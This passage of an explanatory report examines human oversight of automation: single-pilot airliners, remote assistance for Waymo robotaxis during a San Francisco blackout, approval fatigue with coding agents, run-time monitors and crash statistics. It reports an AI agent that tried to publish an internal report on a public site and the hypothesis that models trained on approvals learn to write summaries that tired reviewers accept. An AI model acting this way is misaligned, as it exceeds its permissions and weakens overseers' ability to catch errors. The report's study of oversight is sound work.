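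In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a new airport without waiting for the captain, and in four of these the crew later changed the airport. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong winds had closed it, and realised this only when briefing the captain. The recovery period also worked badly. Most of the captains started helping before it ended, and several pilots called the rule artificial. The study was too small to measure how often these problems would occur, but it suggests a possible weakness in the two-class proposal. A lone pilot may cope with a short, well-practised fire drill but be worse off without a colleague when there is plenty of time to choose an airport, because that is when a colleague can catch a mistake.

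A colleague also notices when a pilot falls ill. In an older simulation, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to detect a subtle incapacity, and Rutten, Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could match this across the range of possible symptoms. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American records from the 1980s, which include 51 cases of an airline pilot becoming incapacitated. The other pilot landed safely in all of them. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The comparison exaggerates the risk of the new proposal, since modern autopilots can keep an aircraft stable and a second pilot would be on board. But that pilot would be asleep, and in a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet would have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an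 oxygen mask.

Pilots' representatives oppose the plan. Simons and Maher (2025), in a medical paper that the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) distributes, argue that research on today's long flights, which always have two pilots on duty, cannot predict how boredom and interrupted sleep would affect a lone pilot. ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) adds that a lone pilot with diarrhoea or cramps might have to declare an incapacity and wake the other pilot. Even healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, according to the EASA study, and the experiments assumed that one pilot would be away for up to two and a half hours. The union wants to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but the EASA study supports the union's main medical objections.

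Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in June 2025 that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot on duty was as safe as flying with two. They did not find that it was dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems in development, so they could not judge how well those systems would replace a second pilot. Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits first on flights with two pilots.

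### EASA's levels for AI

EASA has separate plans for systems that use AI. Its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators describes four levels of such systems, based on what the system does and what is left to the person (EASA, 2026).

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
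| 1 | Helps with information, analysis or decisions | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
| 3 | Operates automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

The levels do not depend on how long the person has to act. An AI that suggested airports for a diversion would be at Level 1, and an AI version of TCAS probably would be too, although the pilot might have half an hour to consider the airport and 5 seconds to obey the collision warning. EASA's paper partly makes up for this by stating that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when things go wrong. That would have been a good question to ask about Boeing's assumptions about MCAS.

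EASA also proposes that the amount of testing should depend on how much people rely on a system. Some AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This exemption is sensible for a calculation that a second program can repeat, but riskier when a tired employee checks the AI's answer by reading it, because reviewers often miss mistakes in advice they have already seen.

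These are still mostly plans. EASA's first proposal for AI rules, published in November 2025, set out general standards for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, and it took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), Level 3 includes operations in which the person responsible is in a remote location or not present at all.

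## How many decisions or machines can one person supervise?

In many AI systems, one person supervises dozens of machines, so whether a decision can wait depends partly on how many others are waiting. A robotaxi that stops for human guidance can usually stand still for 20 seconds without causing trouble. If 400 of them stop at once, the last one to get help may block a junction for several minutes and hold up an ambulance. The delay makes the decision urgent, even though it is no harder to make. Designers therefore have to consider the number of decisions as well as the time available and the possible harm.

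### The fan-out formula

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can run "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on two times: how long a machine can work before it needs a person (*N*), and how long each intervention takes (*I*). One machine occupies a share *I* / (*N* + *I*) of a person's attention, so

machines per person = *N* / *I* + 1.

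The extra 1 is the machine the person is helping while the others run. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs help for one, a person can supervise ten of them.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. Waymo has not given an exact figure for how long a request takes. If it takes 30 seconds, the formula gives 42 × 30 = 1,260 seconds, so each car can send a request about once every 21 minutes. If it takes 10 seconds, the interval falls to 7 minutes. The real intervals could be longer or shorter, because some of the cars are parked and some of the assistants handle collisions instead of routine requests.

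These figures assume that each request arrives just as a worker finishes the last one, and that the worker notices it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to the formula and tested it on a simulation of one person supervising several drones. A drone may wait while the operator works out its problem, is busy with another drone, or has not yet realized that it needs help. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mainly because of the last kind of delay. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

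### Why queues grow before everyone is busy

Requests do not arrive evenly. A worker who has nothing to do for five minutes cannot save that time for the next rush, and a worker who is normally busy 90% of the time has only the remaining 10% in which to clear a backlog. For one worker with randomly timed requests, a standard formula gives the average wait before an answer begins:

wait = *I* × *b* / (1 − *b*),

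where *b* is the share of the time that the worker is busy. The table assumes that requests take 30 seconds on average, with some much longer than others. It compares a worker who has their own group of cars with 70 workers who share all the requests, as Waymo's do.

| Share of time workers are busy | Average wait, one worker | Average wait, pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Almost none |
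| 80% | 2 minutes | Less than 1 second |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | About 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | About 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | About 40 seconds |

Sharing helps a lot, because a request waits only if all 70 people are busy. But it also gives managers little warning of overload. When people are busy 95% of the time, the service still seems quick, but a small further rise in demand can overwhelm it. Seventy people who take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If 154 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 14 a minute. After half an hour, 420 cars are waiting and a new request takes three minutes to reach anyone.

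The table also assumes that each car needs help independently of the others. That is reasonable when the cause is a double-parked van, but not when it is something that affects a whole city at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike", and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams.

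Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they apparently needed outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to move the car in the rest. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

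If all of 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 people could have given the answers in 50 minutes, so the total amount of work does not explain the backlog. It may have formed because most of the requests came within a short period, answers took longer than 30 seconds, or only some of the workers had the right training. Waymo has not published the figures needed to identify the cause.

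SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The hotline was a second queue, and it filled up for the same reason as the first. Waiting at a junction is a tolerable safe state for one car, but not when many cars are waiting and nobody answers the hotline.

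Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had given hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by priority. But according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, it would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

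In the formula, marking blackouts increases *N* because it leaves more decisions to the software. Whether that is safe depends on how often workers had been telling cars not to cross. If they almost never did, the checks were adding delay and little protection. Waymo has not reported how often they did, either.

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, said the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). She and Phil Koopman want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman worries that an earthquake could disable communications as well as traffic lights. Extra staff would not help a car that has lost contact with them, so the software would also need to get the car through a junction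 without human help.

### Software agents and approval fatigue

A software agent can produce far more decisions than a car. To fix one fault in a program, a coding agent may read dozens of files, run commands and change settings, and it may ask its user to approve many of these steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

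Under the fan-out formula, a person can supervise more agents by spending less time on each. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, found that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. At that rate, the formula allows four agents if the user takes 15 seconds to judge each result, and 46 if the user clicks "approve" after one second. The formula counts interventions but doesn't measure their quality, so a firm that judges supervisors by how many agents they handle will reward them for approving work without reading it.

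There is now direct evidence that many people do not read an AI agent's permission requests before approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests. Careful readers would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

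The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. That could explain why they caught so little overall, but it does not easily explain why they got worse as sessions went on. They may instead have seemed to get worse because the people who reached 50 requests were those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic was also making the case for a change to its product.

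Anthropic has since replaced most of these requests with an automatic check, which it calls auto mode. The check blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. Human testers refused only six that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. If the check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then has to take over unprepared, like Bainbridge's operators. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

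Experienced users had already been moving away from approving each step. In the earlier study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were actively monitoring the agent. They may have been, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Users who quickly notice that an agent is wasting their time can still miss a harmful action, such as deleting a database.

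### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while tracking the agent's plan, its tools and the possible effects of each step. To save effort, they take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. They also lose practice at the underlying work. Developers may then train the next model on users' approvals, which could teach it to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

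The evidence on vigilance and automation bias supports the first part of this argument well. The evidence on lost skills is thinner, as the colonoscopy studies showed. The training loop is a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in a deployed agent, but it gives developers a good reason not to count an approval as proof that the action was right.

Reducing the workload may not make the job much better. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. They had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a tiny load compared with approving an agent's commands, and could choose when to do it. They still found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference.

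The researchers then changed the software the tutors used. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to look at made the work more interesting, and tutors liked sharing examples with each other. They still doubted whether their comments mattered, and reasonably so, because the lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for the lack of a connection between what overseers report and what the system does. The study had eight tutors and did not count the errors they caught, so it shows how they experienced the job but cannot tell us how well they did it.

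### Asking people less often

The simplest way to reduce requests is to ask only about steps that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its interface for developers were irreversible, such as e-mailing a customer. At that rate, a person would approve eight steps in 1,000. But the estimate relies on Claude's classifications, and irreversible steps are as hard to recognise in software as in a robot's kitchen. One of Anthropic's own agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Both steps are uploads, but only the second could have leaked the report permanently. The rule also misses harm that builds up through many small reversible steps. It would not have reduced requests in San Francisco, where every car had to cross dark junctions, because a crossing cannot be undone.

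Reviewing a sample works differently, because the outputs take effect whether or not anyone reads them. If the eight tutors each read five different conversations a week, they would cover 40. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 has a 33% chance of appearing in a random sample of that size, and a 99% chance of appearing over 12 weeks. A fault that affects one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance over the same period. Sampling is therefore useful for finding common faults but will probably miss rare disasters, and some people will already have received the bad output before a tutor finds it.

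Grouping requests lets a person judge related steps together. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its single requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people were reading the plans. Approving a plan does not control what the agent does next. If the person reviews finished work instead, the agent has to keep it in a draft or a separate test area until the review. That is easy for code, but a payment can't be held back once it has been sent. A reviewer is also more likely to miss one dangerous line among 500 harmless ones.

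Limiting how fast a system acts keeps its requests below the number that people can handle. Knight Capital needed such a limit on its orders, and Waymo in effect imposed one when it suspended its service. The timing of a limit matters, because reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo's suspension, when stranded cars were still in the streets. A limit also slows useful work and does not prevent a single disastrous action that falls within it.

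A manager setting the limit needs to know how many requests a person can read before their attention fails. Mitchell and colleagues suggest mixing known errors in with the real requests, and giving reviewers a break or different work when they start to miss the errors. They warn that employers could use the same results to rate their staff. Reviewers who fear a bad score might then learn to recognise the planted errors and stop looking for real ones.

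## What can people control when they cannot intervene in time?

An engineer who sets a robot's stopping distance controls the robot without being there when it stops. Lee wants people to handle all urgent decisions this way and to correct the system afterwards. Manheim and Homewood give the simple example of a fuel-injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to oversee, so its designers build limits into its controls in advance. Such limits can replace a person only if the designers have formally described the whole system and every scenario in which the limits must hold. This is routine for a pump but infeasible for a car in a city, so car developers combine several partial protections.

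### Before the first passenger

The crudest protection is to keep the system out of conditions it cannot handle. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways and drove mostly in city traffic. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that 48% of the cars' more serious crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes in the same urban areas. A ban on driving in fog is harder to enforce than a ban on freeways, because the car has to recognise fog but can avoid freeways using only a map.

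Within the permitted conditions, people decide in advance how the car should respond to emergencies they can foresee. Much of this work is ranking priorities. The designers of Auto GCAS put avoiding harm to the pilot above preventing a crash, and Waymo's school bus fault arose because the software ranked clearing the road above waiting. Engineers, lawyers and paramedics can debate such a ranking for months, which no driver can do in an emergency. But the right ranking helps only if the software recognises the situation.

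Engineers can test the software in simulation. Lee points out that a simulation is easy to reset, and that engineers can change one detail at a time or create emergencies too dangerous to stage in real life. They can also vary the simulated world at random so that the software does not learn the quirks of one version. Trials on a closed track then add some of the disorder that a simulation leaves out.

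Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But the test consists of situations that human mistakes created, so it would not reveal a mistake that only software makes, such as the tracking fault in Uber's car in Tempe.

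Developers bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that a car is acceptably safe in central Phoenix. That claim rests on narrower ones, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, and each needs its own evidence. Waymo's main claim is that its system achieves an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company groups the possible hazards, sets a standard for each group, and checks the evidence against those standards before release.

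A safety case is reliable only if someone has tried hard to find its flaws. Boeing's assessment of MCAS made flawed assumptions about how pilots would respond. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review later found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was already safe after so many years of flying.

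### A simple program that watches a complex one

Engineers can also build in a limit that operates while the system runs. A run-time monitor is a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex one and switches to a safe action when a limit is about to be crossed. A well-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It works in a loop:

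1. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can fully verify, proposes a command.
2. A simple checker predicts where that command would leave the machine a moment later.
3. The checker calculates whether a backup controller could still keep the machine within its safety limit from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over immediately.
5. The complex controller regains control only when the machine meets conditions that engineers set beforehand.

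The backup can be slow and clumsy, as long as engineers have verified it. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one that used older rules from the 747.

Step 3 matters most. A checker that waited for the car to reach the safety limit would switch too late, so it has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. The checker runs every *T* seconds, and in that time the complex controller could accelerate at up to *a*. The backup brakes at *b*, and engineers want a margin *m* left over. The checker lets the command through only if

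gap ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b* + *m*.

The first two terms cover the distance the car might travel before the next check, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. For a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is checked every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², the smallest safe gap is 38 metres, including a 2-metre margin. The table shows what happens if the checker allows one last command at that gap and the backup then brakes.

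| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything is as the engineers assumed | The car stops 2 metres short |
| The road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared | The car hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h |
| The sensor reads the gap as 10 metres longer than it is | The car hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h |
| The sensor does not detect the obstacle | The backup never brakes |

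In each of these cases, engineers could prove that the program follows its rule, and the car would still crash because the rule was written for a different road. They could assume a wet road at all times, but the minimum gap would then be 55 metres, and the car would keep braking in ordinary traffic.

The checker also needs its own source of information. If it reads the same faulty sensor as the complex controller, both will be wrong. MCAS was an extreme case of this weakness because it relied on a single sensor.

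A more basic restriction is that the limit must be simple to state. Distance, speed and height are easy to compare with a number. Enforcing "Do not pass a school bus whose lights are flashing" requires a program that can recognise the bus and read its lights, and that program is about as hard to verify as the one it checks. Run-time monitors therefore protect well against hitting things that the sensors measure reliably, but much less well against misunderstanding a scene.

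### Releasing it slowly

Developers can start small to limit the harm from problems they have missed. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to company figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. Waymo opened its service in San Francisco and Los Angeles only after Phoenix.

The same method works for software updates, but a small trial reveals only common faults. In late 2025, about 3,000 Waymo cars were driving two million miles a week, or about 670 miles each. If an update caused one collision every 500,000 miles, a trial in 50 cars would take about 15 weeks on average to produce the first collision. The whole fleet would have four a week. Waiting for rare faults to appear in a small trial also delays the repairs in the update.

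After a system is released, control depends on learning about incidents quickly. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but Teoh and colleagues found the reports awkward to use. Companies had filed 1,692 records for 977 separate incidents, and nearly all the written accounts had passages blacked out. Companies don't have to report miles driven, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so the public can't tell whether its competitors' crash counts are high.

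Once an investigation finds a fault, the company can correct the software, narrow the conditions in which it operates or withdraw it. Only withdrawal works before anyone understands the cause. Corrections can fail, and NHTSA is still examining whether Waymo's school bus update did.

### How many miles without a death?

Regulators would like to know whether a driverless fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do, and deaths are so rare that this takes an enormous distance to establish. Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles and nobody dies. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, and deaths happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

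e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

For a fleet with no deaths on its record, the upper bound is the death rate above which that record would be very surprising. The record shows that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers only if this bound is no higher than the human rate. NHTSA (2026) puts the human rate at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

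| Human death rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (roughly the 2024 rate) | 250 million |
| 1.10 (2025) | 273 million |
| 1.02 (first half of 2026) | 294 million |

The 2025 figure is the better yardstick, because a half-year leaves out seasonal differences. As human driving becomes safer, the required distance grows.

A first death raises the distance needed to pass the test from 273 million miles to about 430 million, and a second raises it to about 570 million. One death does not prove that the fleet is dangerous, and even a fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail the test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 273 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one with 80% fewer deaths would have a death within that distance almost half the time.

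By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. But the company does not publish a separate count of deaths, and says it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Its totals imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, but do not show how many were fatal. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match average human drivers, and called its claims to be saving lives already "hype". The fleet has since grown so much that the 20-year figure no longer applies, but Waymo would still need to avoid any deaths.

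The national death rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it covers rural highways, motorcycles and trucks. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer one. On ordinary roads in the urban areas where Waymo operated, human drivers were in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate counts vehicles rather than deaths, so a two-car crash that kills one person counts twice. By that measure, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, half the distance needed under the national rate. That difference is a good reason to choose the benchmark before looking at the results.

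Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

The calculation also treats the fleet as one driver whose ability never changes. Waymo updates its software repeatedly, so some of its 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. An update could also put the same fatal fault in thousands of cars on the same day, and the resulting deaths would not be independent.

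### Driverless cars and human drivers

Injuries are now common enough to compare. Waymo publishes its own analysis, and Teoh and colleagues did another for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

| Crashes per million miles | Driverless Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo, 271.3 million miles to June 2026** | | | |
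| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| **IIHS, 50 million miles, 2021 to 2024** | | | |
| Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Any injury, among those crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |

Waymo's crash rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because Waymo has to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention, while people fail to report about a third of injury crashes. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues instead read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of 736 incidents, and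 counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars.

These choices make a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27, partly because it includes Oakland and surrounding areas. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is about half the IIHS figure, whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction based on its own estimate for human drivers. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but Waymo's rate is lower than both human figures.

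The IIHS study is close to a replication because it reached a similar answer with a different method. It is not fully independent, though, because it took its mileage from Waymo and relied on accounts that the companies wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows why relying on company accounts matters. Jang had a language model read such accounts and identify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven, apparently because it followed the company's wording.

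Jang compared the mix of crashes rather than their rate, which didn't require mileage data and so could include every company. Turns across another vehicle's path accounted for a share of driverless crashes less than half as large as their share of human ones. Crashes involving only one vehicle also made up a much smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. This last result comes from recorded points of contact, so the companies' wording should not have affected it.

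The rate studies show a similar pattern. By Waymo's count, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169. Software that brakes well can do little to prevent a crash when the driver behind brakes badly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the company's more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

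Injuries fell partly because there were fewer people to hurt. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, and Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. This reply is strong, and the lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police supports it.

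Critics also object to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, while a robotaxi mostly replaces a professional. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found that Waymo had 1.5 times as high a rate of crashes causing death or serious injury as New York's for-hire drivers. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) covered the findings, but the researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Whether Waymo is safer than professional drivers remains an open question, since the company says no public data cover them well enough. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that accounts for old cars but not for drunk drivers. In that study, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model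 cars with human drivers.

This is good evidence that one company could remove the driver, in selected cities and with remote workers available, and have fewer crashes than ordinary drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) accepts that conclusion "on a limited scale" but warns that federal data are too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. The figures do not extend to Waymo's competitors, and they do not show whether an attentive person behind the wheel would have prevented some of the remaining crashes. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened while a person was supervising the automation. Waymo does not publish how far its cars drove under supervision, so outsiders cannot compare crash rates with and without a supervisor, which would best measure what a supervisor adds.

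### Situations that nobody listed

Lee's proposal depends on people thinking of emergencies in advance, and they will always miss some. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then carried out a response its designers had chosen for collisions, which was to pull over out of traffic. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about six metres. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month and recalled 950 of them to change the response.

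Defenders of automation can answer that people often fail in unfamiliar situations too, as the crew of Air France 447 did. A human driver would not handle every situation the designers missed, particularly if that driver had been reading. Designers also do not have to foresee each event separately, because a monitor that preserves stopping distance works for a fallen tree as well as for a parked van, provided the sensors detect both. Waymo argues that its cars regularly encounter situations that one driver might see once in a lifetime, and a correction after one incident can reach every car.

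That answer is convincing for the first impact in San Francisco, when a human driver would also have had almost no time to react, but it does not excuse what the car did next. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. The Cruise car had stopped, so the decision to move again could have waited for a person.

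## Who is responsible when human oversight fails?

The Cruise car had nobody at the wheel, so the company had to answer for what the car did. When an organisation appoints a person to watch a system, that person is the obvious one to blame. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. Such blame is fair only if the person could have changed the result, which requires time to act, information about what was going wrong, the skill to respond, and the authority to overrule the machine.

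People in several of the cases above lacked at least one of these. The Lion Air pilots had authority over their aircraft, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. Knight's technicians had 45 minutes, but no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. In such cases, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever should have supplied what was missing, usually the designer or the employer. A supervisor who had all four and failed to use them deserves some blame, but that does not excuse anyone else. The driver in Tempe could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, but Uber shares the blame because it chose to depend on one bored person.

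### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law tries to settle part of this before anything goes wrong. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, which appears with its 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They can build safeguards into the system or specify safeguards for the customer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing the overseeing must be able to

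- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system; and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The organisation using the system must then choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Compliance Kit's guide for businesses.

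These duties cover information, skill and authority fairly well, but Article 14 does not mention time. It requires oversight to suit the "context of use", and a court could decide that a reviewer with 400 cases a day is not providing effective oversight, but the article sets no maximum caseload. The stop button is also useful only if the system can stop safely, which an aircraft in flight cannot.

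The Act explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable awareness of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness is a weak remedy, since a chatbot's errors misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI. A warning may even hurt the reviewer, because an employer can later say the reviewer knew about the problem.

Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may lead to someone being detained.

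None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

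The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own product-safety laws, which are supposed to adopt similar requirements eventually. The 2026 amendments added machinery to this group, so most factory robots will come under machinery law. This division slightly resembles Lee's two classes, but it groups robots with cars and sorts products instead of decisions. For example, a car's choice of route falls under the same law as its emergency braking, and hospital software that detects a stopped heart can fall under Article 14 along with software that reads mammograms.

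### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. One exception is explicit consent, but a company that relies on it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

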